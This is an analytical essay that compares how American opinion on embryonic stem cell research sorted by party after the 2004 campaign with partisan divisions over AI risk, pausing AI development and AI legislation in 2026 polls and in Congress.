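The campaign had aimed at Republicans, but the party gap grew from 7 points to 23 because Democrats rallied to their candidate's side, while Republicans moved slightly in the same direction. In December Republicans split evenly, 45% to 45%, so they were still a good target for a wedge campaign. Nisbet and Markowitz describe the issue as prominent in the 2006 and 2008 elections as well.

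Pew's two polls are almost three years apart, so they don't show exactly when opinion changed. Gallup asks its question every year, and its *Republicans Move to the Right on Several Moral Issues* reports that Democrats, including independents who lean Democratic, became 14 points more accepting between May 2004 and May 2005. If both questions measured the same shift, most of it happened between May and December 2004.

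Gallup suggested that, along with the campaign, the deaths in those months of Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease, and the actor Christopher Reeve, who had been paralysed, might have helped raise support. Sympathy for famous patients may explain why support rose among Republicans and independents in Pew's polls. It poorly explains why Democrats moved two or three times as far, since Reagan was a Republican president.

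### The party gap from 2002 to 2026

Gallup's moral question is the best record of the party gap because its wording has stayed the same for 24 years. The years below are those with available party figures. Gallup sometimes groups independents who lean towards a party with that party's supporters, which can shift a figure by a couple of points. In 2005, for example, 47% of Republicans called the research acceptable, or 49% with leaners included.

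| May of | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | All adults | Leaners included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 54% | 52% | 2 | 52% | yes |
| 2005 | 72% | 47% | 25 | 60% | no |
| 2006 | 68% | 51% | 17 | 61% | no |
| 2007 | 77% | 50% | 27 | 64% | no |
| 2009 | 74% | 41% | 33 | 57% | yes |
| 2012 | 72% | 44% | 28 | 58% | no |
| 2026 | not given | not given | 24 to 38 | 59% | no |

The 2005 figures come from Gallup's *Americans OK With Using Embryos in Medical Research* (2005), and the 2007 figures from Gallup (2007), which also reported that the party groups were almost equally accepting from 2002 through 2004. The 2012 breakdown comes from the Center for Genetics and Society's *America* (2012). Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* lists stem cell research among seven subjects on which the parties differ by 24 to 38 points in 2026.

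Each poll reached about 1,000 people, so each party's figure is based on a few hundred answers, and chance can shift the gap by around ten points from one poll to the next. So the dip in 2006 may be due to chance. The increase between 2002 and 2005 was more than twice as large as such a shift, and the gap was far above two points in every later poll.

Among all adults, acceptance rose from 52% in 2002 to 59% in 2026, with a high of 66% in 2018 and 2020. This modest overall rise hid a larger change in opinion by party, to which the two parties contributed very unequally. Gallup (2014) found that Democrats had grown significantly more accepting over 12 years, while Republicans' views on moral issues in general had changed little. From 2002 to 2007, the Republican figure stayed between 47% and 53%.

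The largest Republican shift came in 2009, when acceptance of stem cell research fell from 50% to 41% in a year. Republicans may have been reacting to President Obama's expansion of federal funding that March, but in the same poll their acceptance of divorce fell by 12 points and of gambling by six, and Obama had made no policy on either. The people who still called themselves Republicans after the 2008 defeat may have been more conservative, or the sample may have been more conservative by chance. By 2012 acceptance of stem cell research had recovered only to 44%, which suggests that some of the change was real.

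Opinion on funding, the question on which Bush and Kerry disagreed, seems to have followed the 2004 campaign more closely than opinion on morality did. In October 2004, the last month of the campaign, Gallup asked whether the government should lift or ease its limits on funding, and 76% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said it should. That 39-point gap is the widest in any of these polls. By May 2005 it had narrowed to 24 points because Democratic support had fallen to 60%. It was 27 points in April 2007, when Republican support had risen to 45%. There is no reading from before October 2004, so nobody can say how wide the gap was when the campaign began.

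Pew Research Center's *Declining Majority of Americans Favor Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2008) reported that 60% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans put research first in August 2007. Support had fallen eight points in each party since December 2004, so the gap was unchanged at 23 points.

All of this is party sorting, with little sign of polarization. In a 2005 Virginia Commonwealth University survey, 27% of people were strongly in favour and 18% strongly opposed, so more than half had mild views or none. But polarization is a change over time, which one year's result can't show.

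### Changing opinions or changing parties

Matthew Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* uses stem cells as an example of party sorting. Once leaders had divided on the issue, he wrote, "ordinary voters took their cues from elites" and brought their opinions into line with their party. The polls above cannot confirm this, because Gallup and Pew questioned different people each time, and some supporters of the research may have become Democrats instead of changing their opinions.

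To find out which happened, a researcher has to question the same people more than once. Levendusky (2009), in *On-Line Appendix for The Partisan Sort*, used 1990s surveys that did this. He identified people who disagreed with their party's leaders on an issue, such as Republicans who wanted more government spending, and checked their views two years later. On spending, 35% of them had moved their opinion towards the party without changing their party attachment. On nearly every issue, this was more common than changing party to fit the opinion. Among people who brought their ideology and party into line between 1994 and 1996, 75% changed whether they called themselves liberal or conservative, 9% changed party, and the rest changed both.

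Abortion was the exception, because people who disagreed with their party about it most often changed neither their view nor their party. Democrats who opposed school busing in the 1970s had also tended to keep both, even though their party's platform supported busing. Levendusky suspects that people resist party cues when an issue is emotional, easy to understand and constantly discussed, because they already know what they think. In a 1992 survey, fewer than 1% of respondents had no answer to the question on abortion, compared with 15% for the one on government spending.

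People were freer to take up a party's position on stem cell research than on abortion, because some had no opinion on the research and few found it easy to understand. In 2002, 19% of people had no answer to Pew's question, and 6% had none to Gallup's. In a 2005 survey, 22% said they were "very clear" about the difference between the main types of stem cell research. But because the research concerns embryos, someone with a fixed view of abortion might have applied it to embryos in a dish.

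Levendusky also ran an experiment, reported in *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters* (2010), to see whether clearer cues cause people to follow their party. In November 2007, he asked 1,763 people who identified with or leaned towards a party about five obscure issues, such as whether air traffic controllers should work for private firms. One group saw a chart in which members of Congress from the two parties stood far apart. Another saw a chart with the parties on the same sides but closer together and overlapping somewhat, and a control group saw no chart. People shown the divided Congress were four to five percentage points more likely to take their party's position strongly than those shown the less divided one.

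The effect is small, but the two charts differed only a little, and real politicians announce their disagreements more clearly. Levendusky deliberately left out stem cells, explaining that by 2007 the issue was so prominent that he could not have changed what people believed about the parties' positions. He expected leaders to have most of their influence while an issue is new, and stem cells were no longer a new issue. His results therefore support his account of 2004 only indirectly.

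Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, tested how party polarization affects the way people respond to arguments. They gave people strong and weak arguments for and against offshore oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. Participants also learned which party supported the policy, and whether the parties were close together or far apart.

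People tended to favour the side with the stronger argument, even against their own party, when the parties were not far apart. When the parties were far apart, people followed their own party whether its argument was strong or weak, and were more confident in their opinions. If voters treated stem cells the same way, the strength of the arguments for seeking cures or protecting embryos would have mattered most before 2004, while Republican leaders were still visibly divided, and much less afterwards. Pew's polls are consistent with this, since the party gap was the same size in 2007 as in 2004, but they are weak evidence because nobody varied the arguments people heard.

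### Party against beliefs about science

Nisbet and Markowitz found that beliefs about science predicted support for stem cell research better than party did, which is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Levendusky's account.

They built the prediction in stages, starting with the year of the survey and each person's age, sex, race, education, income, ideology, religion, church attendance, view of abortion and self-rated knowledge of science. They then added party, and finally people's optimism and reservations about science. At each stage they calculated a chi-square, which here measures how much closer the prediction came to people's answers. The chi-square was 44 for adding party and 470 for adding the beliefs about science.

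The comparison depends on which variables were already in the model. Liberals tend to be Democrats, and people who want abortion banned tend to be Republicans. When ideology and abortion views are entered first, any explanatory power they share with party is attributed to them. The effect of party is then only the remaining difference between, say, a moderate Democrat and a moderate Republican who go to church equally often and agree about abortion. Most of the improvement in fit, a chi-square of 1,960, came from the first stage.

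Controlling for views on abortion seems fair. Levendusky's evidence is that party cues rarely change those views, so they can affect support independently of party. Believing that abortion should always be illegal lowered predicted support more than twice as much as being a Republican instead of a Democrat. Controlling for ideology is harder to justify. If people commonly call themselves conservative because they are Republicans, this control removes part of the influence of party itself. The 44 is therefore best read as a minimum.

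Two other features of the comparison tend to understate the influence of party. First, the surveys run from 2002 to 2010, and interviewers had finished three of the eight by mid-September 2004, when fewer than half of voters knew Kerry's position. Averaging those surveys with later ones partly hides any influence party gained later. Second, one of the statements used to measure reservations about science was that research "doesn't pay enough attention to the moral values of society". Someone angry about embryo research would probably agree with that because of stem cells, so the reservations may partly result from the opinion they are supposed to explain.

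Even so, people who agreed with both statements of reservation about science were less supportive than people who disagreed with both, by about the same margin that Republicans trailed Democrats. A person's views on science predicted their opinion better than their party did.

Optimism about science cannot explain why the party gap over embryonic stem cell research grew between 2002 and 2010. The people most optimistic about science were 27 points more likely to favour the research than the most pessimistic in both years, so the difference was the same size before and after 2004. Support rose in both groups, and each contained similar shares of Democrats and Republicans.

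The party gap also opened earlier among people with college degrees. College-educated Democrats and Republicans already disagreed strongly in 2002, while those without degrees, about 72% of the sample, divided only after the 2004 election and never by as much. The extra gap among graduates was nearly as large as the average difference between the parties in the whole sample. Nisbet and Markowitz attribute this to attention, since people with more education are quicker to notice what party leaders think and to adjust. Some voters had therefore divided by party before 2004, but too few to show up in the average, which is why party seemed to have no effect until then.

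### Which step did the sorting

The moral argument over stem cells came first, and it did not divide the parties. Both sides had made their full moral case to the public by the end of 2001, yet in May 2002 Democrats and Republicans gave Gallup nearly the same answers. In both parties, people who already had strong religious views or firm opinions on abortion drew their own conclusions from the argument. The moral argument probably also made stem cells attractive to campaign strategists, since a choice between cures and embryos is easier to put in a speech than a choice between funding rules.

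In 2004 most voters learned where the parties stood on stem cell research. Independents are a useful comparison because they heard the same campaign but had no party to follow. Between March 2002 and December 2004, support for the research rose by nine points among independents, seven among Republicans and 23 among Democrats. Sympathy for patients and arguments about cures may explain a rise of roughly seven to nine points. The additional 14 points or so among Democrats look like the effect of learning their party's position. This rough estimate assumes that Democrats were no easier to persuade than independents, but liberal Democrats may well have been, since their support rose by 30 points.

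The timing supports the same explanation. Nisbet and Markowitz's surveys ran each September until 2005, and the party gap in them appeared to widen only after the 2004 election. If Reagan's death in June or his son's convention speech in July had been enough to divide the parties, the September 2004 survey should have shown a wider gap. Knowledge of Kerry's position spread in the weeks after that survey. Nisbet and Markowitz read the trend from a chart and did not test it formally, so the exact month is uncertain.

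The effects of leaders' cues and of the 2004 campaign are hard to separate, because most voters received the cues through the campaign. College graduates had already split along party lines by 2002, which shows that cues could work without a campaign on people who paid attention to politics. Bush had held his position since August 2001, but most voters did not know the Democratic position until Kerry ran on it.

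Bush seems to have had much less influence on opinion in his own party. Republican acceptance of the research stayed near 50% while he threatened and then used his veto, and in April 2007, when Gallup asked whether he should veto a second funding bill, 44% of Republicans said no. Republicans had heard some of their own leaders support the research, and many had presumably heard about the patients too. The party gap that has lasted since 2005 arose mostly because Democrats came to agree with their nominee.

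## How far voters' views of AI risk divide by party

Gallup has asked Americans the same stem cell question for 24 years. No poll series on AI is that long, and pollsters have worded their AI questions in many different ways, so the size of the party gap depends on the question. In 2026 polls the gap ranges from five to about 25 points, with Democrats more worried each time.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

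In the spring of 2026, Democrats and Republicans held similar views on the speed of AI development. In a YouGov (2026) poll on May 9–11, 77% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans said AI development was moving too fast. When YouGov asked a similar question between May 29 and June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

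By late September the gap looked much wider. In a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran on September 24–28, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, against about half of Republicans (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The share of Democrats who said so had barely changed since early May, while the share of Republicans had dropped by almost 20 points.

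Between the two polls, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with his warning, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, and President Trump opposed one. Some Republicans may have changed their answer after learning of his position. The pollsters may also reach different people, since anyone can join YouGov's panel, while NORC recruits its panel by random sampling. The answer options do not explain the difference, because nearly everyone in both polls chose "too fast," "about right" or "too slow." Only a repeat poll by the same pollster could settle whether views changed.

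### Whether AI could end humanity

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the best evidence of how views of catastrophic AI risk have changed over time. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI might wipe out the human race. In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives did. Similarly, support for stem cell research rose far more among Democrats than among Republicans between 2002 and 2004.

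This is hard to reconcile with the polls on how fast AI should develop, in which Republicans seemed to be the ones whose views changed. Perhaps some Republicans stopped wanting AI to slow down without becoming any less afraid of it.

The figures also compare liberals with conservatives, which can exaggerate the difference between the parties. In March 2002, liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans were 23 points apart on stem cells, while the parties as a whole were seven points apart. A 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives on AI could likewise mean a party gap of ten points or less.

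Direct comparisons suggest a partisan gap of about 10 points. In March 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, which the London firm Public First ran online on September 13–15, asked about AI itself. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The most frightened group, the 17% who thought it "almost certain", divided evenly between Harris and Trump voters (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

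A few days later, a broader question showed a 24-point gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Respondents may have been thinking of lost jobs or privacy as well as extinction, and Democrats worry more about some of these. The question also captured differences in how serious people thought the risks were. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked whether AI was a risk to society at all, more than 80% of each party said yes, which left little room for a gap.

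Clearer Thinking used a regression to estimate how well each of a person's characteristics predicts their concern about AI when the others stay fixed. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. All the characteristics together explained only 8% of the variation in concern, and only being a woman and being spiritual had noticeable, though modest, effects.

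In surveys from 2001 to 2003, party had no significant effect on stem cell opinion either. But religion strongly predicted it, so Republican leaders who opposed the research could appeal to churchgoers. Clearer Thinking found no group whose views on AI stand out as clearly.

### Slowing down or keeping ahead

Politico's poll also asked people to choose between two positions, and 48% agreed that AI is already good enough and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks. Another 31% said companies should keep building because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%.

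Competition with China is a likely reason for Republicans to support continued AI development. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with countries like China on AI. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say this about both competition and economic growth, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm. Yet most people in both parties also thought it highly important to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Many Republicans therefore want the country to compete with China and keep AI under control, and a politician who says it cannot do both is asking them to choose between those goals.

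When polls make voters choose between caution and speed in general terms, large majorities choose caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted careful development and two in ten wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities across voter groups favored caution. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, while 10% and 18% put innovation first.

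Poll respondents can support "safety" without accepting any tradeoff, while a pause has an obvious downside. But safety rules can be very popular even when the question states a downside. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% opposed this. If Republicans are a third of adults, then even if every opponent were a Republican, only about 27% of Republicans would oppose the standards. On this evidence, the parties are much further apart over a pause than over rules.

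### Feelings about AI, companies and government

Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in the early years, but by June 2025 the parties were nearly even, at 51% and 50%. The national figure had hardly changed since 2023, so if Republicans were still more worried in 2023, they must have become less worried since then while Democrats became more so.

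In a March 2026 NBC poll of 1,000 registered voters, 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively. Only Iran was less popular among the subjects the poll asked about (Washington Times, 2026). Republicans split evenly, while 56% of Democrats had a negative view and 20% a positive one. In YouGov's late May poll, 46% of Republicans expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally and 28% a negative one, while more Democrats expected harm than benefit.

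*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares two Pew surveys that asked how much people trust those in charge of AI. The table shows the share with little or no confidence in them, with independents who lean towards a party counted as its supporters.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 54% | 70% | –16 |
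| | 2026 | 67% | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 59% | 60% | –1 |
| | 2026 | 59% | 65% | 53% | 12 |

The reversal on government probably has little to do with AI. A Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, and voters tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. CBS News found the same party gap in June 2026. Two-thirds of Americans, including most Democrats and independents, doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, while Republicans were split.

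Overall distrust of AI companies stayed at 59%, but a 12-point gap opened between the parties, where there had been none. The change of president can explain this party sorting only indirectly, because the same companies were building AI in both years. Perhaps Democrats had come to see the companies as allies of the president.

### Data centers and jobs

Some of the differences are over local and practical matters. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their area, a gap of 19 points. YouGov's late May poll put opposition at 64% and 52%, a gap of 12. Opposition may have grown among Republicans between the polls, but a third of the Republicans in Annenberg's survey chose "neither", and a question that discourages that answer would lead some of them to choose a side.

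The environment seems to be part of the reason. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans grew more concerned over the year about AI's environmental impact. "Unified" overstates the agreement on data centers, though most Republicans in YouGov's poll did oppose having one nearby.

Annenberg found that 37% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were very or somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. This 16-point gap is one of several on ordinary worries about AI that are larger than the gap on whether AI could destroy humanity.

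### Which party voters trust, and how much they care

Voters have not consistently favored either party on AI. In the March NBC poll, reproduced by the blog The Greek Courier (2026), 20% of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% thought Democrats were. A third said neither was good at it, and 24% said the parties were about the same.

Polls in September disagreed about which party voters preferred on AI. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which they led. They trailed by 32 points among voters under 30 and led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage and found that nearly two-thirds of voters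 favoured regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) also found that independents sided with Democrats on AI, and that 71% of people preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails.

Opinion may have turned towards Democrats during September, but the polls' wording differs too much to tell. The AP-NORC poll, from the end of the month, let people say they trusted neither party, and about four in ten did. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said their own party was better on AI, which is weak party loyalty for a subject so much in the news.

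Voters' views of AI risk may not have mattered much to their votes. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, a magazine, in late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, so only about 2% did both.

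Jain's poll predates the September warnings, which may have raised these figures since. Its results still help explain why the parties were slow to divide. Voters who care little about an issue have little reason to find out where their party stands, and few will punish it for taking a side they oppose.

### How much the figures can bear

A question's wording can change the answers by more than the gap between the parties. Answers to these five questions from 2026 about the end of humanity range from 22% to 73%.

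| What people agreed with | When | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | May–June | 22% |
| It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | May–June | 27% |
| They are concerned that a technology will end the human race | March | 41% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September | 63% |
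| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | September | 73% |

The two highest figures come from September, when warnings filled the news, which may account for some of the difference. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that someone thinks extinction is likely or that they think it would be terrible however unlikely. A person who puts the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully answer yes to the last question and no to the first two. The ambiguity also affects the party gap, because liberals could have become more "concerned" since 2023 without thinking extinction any more likely.

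The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that in the closest Senate races 55% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about growth, and 19% were more excited. An official of the AI Policy Network, which wants AI legislation, used the institute's polling to urge lawmakers to act. Pew, which does not campaign for a law, found a similar result, with 52% more concerned and 9% more excited. Sponsors have more influence through the questions they choose. *Trump and AI*, which names no sponsor, posed a choice between safety and innovation that left out China.

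The party figures are less certain than the national ones because they come from smaller samples. Annenberg interviewed 646 Democrats, 519 Republicans and 115 independents, so the margin of error is about four points for Democrats and about nine for independents. Independents were a useful comparison group in the stem cell polls, but their numbers on AI are unstable. In YouGov's polls, their figure on the question about speed fell from 69% in early May to 59% three weeks later.

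Politico's comparison of Harris and Trump voters has the same limitation. The poll's 2.2-point margin of error applies to the whole sample. If the sample included about 650 voters for each candidate, chance could change the gap between the two groups by five or six points. The gaps of 10 points on extinction and 14 on a pause are therefore probably real, but the difference between 10 and 14 could be due to chance.

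### The nearest stem cell year

The pause question is the best one to compare with the stem cell polls because, like Pew's choice between new cures and protecting embryos, it made people weigh a technology's benefits against a serious objection.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put stem cell research first, March 2002 | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| Want to pause AI, September 2026 (Harris and Trump voters) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
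| Put stem cell research first, December 2004 | 68% | 45% | 23 |

AI falls about halfway between the two. Trump voters split 44% for a pause and 40% against, much like Republicans in December 2004, who split 45% to 45% on stem cells. Democrats were not yet as united on AI as they had been on stem cells in 2004.

Other evidence also points to the weeks before the 2004 election as the parallel. In mid-September 2026, 55% of likely voters in *Trump and AI* said that Trump cared more about innovation than safety, close to the 58% who knew Bush's position on stem cells in September 2004. Many of Trump's supporters had not yet picked up the party cue. Only 42% of Republicans said he cared more about innovation, and 28% thought he put safety first. While 77% of Republicans approved of his work as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were unsure.

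Some polls suggest a later point in the stem cell fight. The gaps of about 25 points on speed and 24 on very serious risks, both from late September, are as large as the stem cell gap after the 2004 election. The gaps of five and nine points in YouGov's May polls are closer to the stem cell gap in 2002. If all these polls are right, the party gap on AI grew in one summer by much of the amount that took more than two years over stem cells. Differences in wording and between pollsters probably account for part of the change, and the true gap at the end of September was probably closer to the stem cell gap in the autumn of 2004 than to the one after the election.

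In 2004 Democratic voters could learn and adopt Kerry's position on stem cell funding, but in 2026 they had no nominee to follow. Democratic politicians agreed that September that AI was urgent but had no common plan, so Democratic voters who moved towards a pause were probably reacting against Trump or to the warnings themselves. The AP-NORC poll ended five weeks before the midterm elections. If that campaign gave Democrats a clear position to follow, a repeat of Politico's question in the same words should show support for a pause well above 58% among Harris voters.

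## What party leaders, Congress and campaign money are doing on AI

In the autumn of 2004, voters could learn where the parties stood on embryonic stem cell research by comparing the two presidential candidates. At the end of 2026, President Trump's position on AI was almost as easy to identify. He wanted fast development and opposed strict rules. Democratic leaders took several different positions, and some well-known Republicans disagreed with the president.

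### How Congress has divided

The parties in Congress once worked together on AI. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. By June 2026 opinion on Capitol Hill mostly followed party, according to NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. In it, Anusha Mathur classified 256 members as generally positive about AI, generally critical or mixed, based on their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% in either party took the other party's usual view.

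Mathur also emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Worried Democratic staff replied that "critical" was too simple, and she moved about a dozen Democrats to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, from "mixed" to "very positive". Republicans in Congress were comfortable with their party's position, while many Democrats did not want a reputation for opposing AI.

Mathur's labels cover AI in general, so a senator who wants faster permits for power lines counts as positive whatever he thinks about extinction. Two other counts looked at catastrophic risk. In January 2026, Zephaniah Roe used AI models to research and score every member of Congress's statements for *What Washington Says About AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Roe found no partisan pattern in which members took AGI seriously,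 but most of those who worried most about human survival were Democrats.

Roe listed 21 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. Eleven were Democrats, counting Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, and ten were Republicans. According to Roe's notes, ten of the Democrats showed at least some concern about safety, compared with four of the Republicans. The other six Republicans talked mainly about a race with China.

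In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. An AI model graded the statements, and Amram checked the grades of nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. The two counts used different scales, so comparing them can't measure how much concern grew over the year, but they show that a large minority of Congress has now spoken about a danger that few members used to mention.

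The parties are furthest apart on data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Newsweek scored members of Congress from one (sceptic) to five (booster), and on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). The parties were much closer on competing with China, where Republicans averaged 4.4 and Democrats 3.9, according to a summary of the same scorecard, *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026).

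### Republicans who disagree with the White House

Most Republicans who answered Mathur wanted the government to keep out of the industry's way. Representative Tom McClintock of California wrote that "the less government is involved in this, the better", and Representative Vince Fong, also of California, called the president's leadership critical. Nobody she spoke to wanted to do without rules entirely. Many justified light regulation by the need to beat China, though Democrats invoke China too. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (April 2026) found members using the race to defend very different policies, and Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that the phrase was so common it was losing its force.

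The best-known dissenter is Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. He objects partly on moral grounds, and has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". He told Raw Story that "there needs to be legislation on this" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that in mid-September Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day, reported that Trump still opposed regulation and that agreement was hard to find.

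Other Republicans have broken with the president only over data centers. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium on new data centers, and Stacy Garrity, its candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a pause. Rogers and Garrity weren't necessarily agreeing with Hawley, since a candidate can oppose data centers because they raise electricity bills without worrying about what the AI models running in them might do.

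### Democrats, from a ban to no answer

Sanders has gone furthest among members of Congress who caucus with the Democrats. Late in 2025 he was the first member to support a moratorium on data centers, and most Democrats asked about it at the time rejected the idea. In August 2026 he called on the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". The next month he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain warning traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

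Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, leads the House bill for a data center moratorium. The moratorium is a smaller demand than a halt to AI, and her office declined to comment on the halt, though she is often grouped with Sanders.

Other prominent Democrats were more cautious. That August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible 2028 presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call to halt the technology. None said yes, and only one answered directly. About half did not reply, including Kamala Harris and California governor Gavin Newsom.

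| Possible Democratic candidate | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Moratorium on data centers |
| Ro Khanna | Pause on data centers in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin |
| Mark Kelly | No data centers in communities that don't want them |
| Chris Van Hollen, Cory Booker | Data centers should pay their own energy costs |
| Josh Shapiro | Criticism of "irresponsible" data centers |
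| JB Pritzker | End to data centers' tax breaks |
| Rahm Emanuel | "A pause is fine — but then what?" |

Governors Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Pritzker of Illinois had both been friendlier to data centers before. Every answer except Emanuel's is about data centers. The answers would have given little guidance to a Democratic voter who feared human extinction from AI.

Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported in January that some Democrats wanted to attack tech billionaires and protect workers, while others preferred a message friendlier to innovation. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had set up a commission on AI policy, and advocacy groups complained that its leaders had deep ties to big technology companies.

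Mathur's interviews suggest reasons for both positions. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told her that Democrats should find AI companies easy to oppose, since AI threatens union jobs, data centers harm the climate, and the industry has allied itself with Trump. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution pointed to the large sums that AI donors were putting into the election. Some Democrats also fear falling behind China.

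### Bills with sponsors from both parties

Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of AI bills were before Congress by September 2026. Those that deal most directly with catastrophic risk have sponsors from both parties. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which dates from September 29, 2025, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a program to evaluate advanced AI, according to AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The AIP page lists one cosponsor, a Democrat.

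The main AI effort in the House came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they published a draft that would set national rules and override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Democratic commission on AI rejected it, telling the Miami Herald that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and a safety group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, all opposed overriding the states. Yet Ted Lieu, who co-chaired the commission and was vice chair of the House Democrats, said the commission did not speak for the party. His House office later posted an interview in which he praised Obernolte and Trahan for the attempt.

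On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traced to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act's five original cosponsors included Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. The bill would require the largest developers of frontier AI to publish information about their models, report serious safety incidents, submit to independent audits and assess catastrophic risks. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) adds that smaller developers would have lighter duties and that national standards would replace differing state rules.

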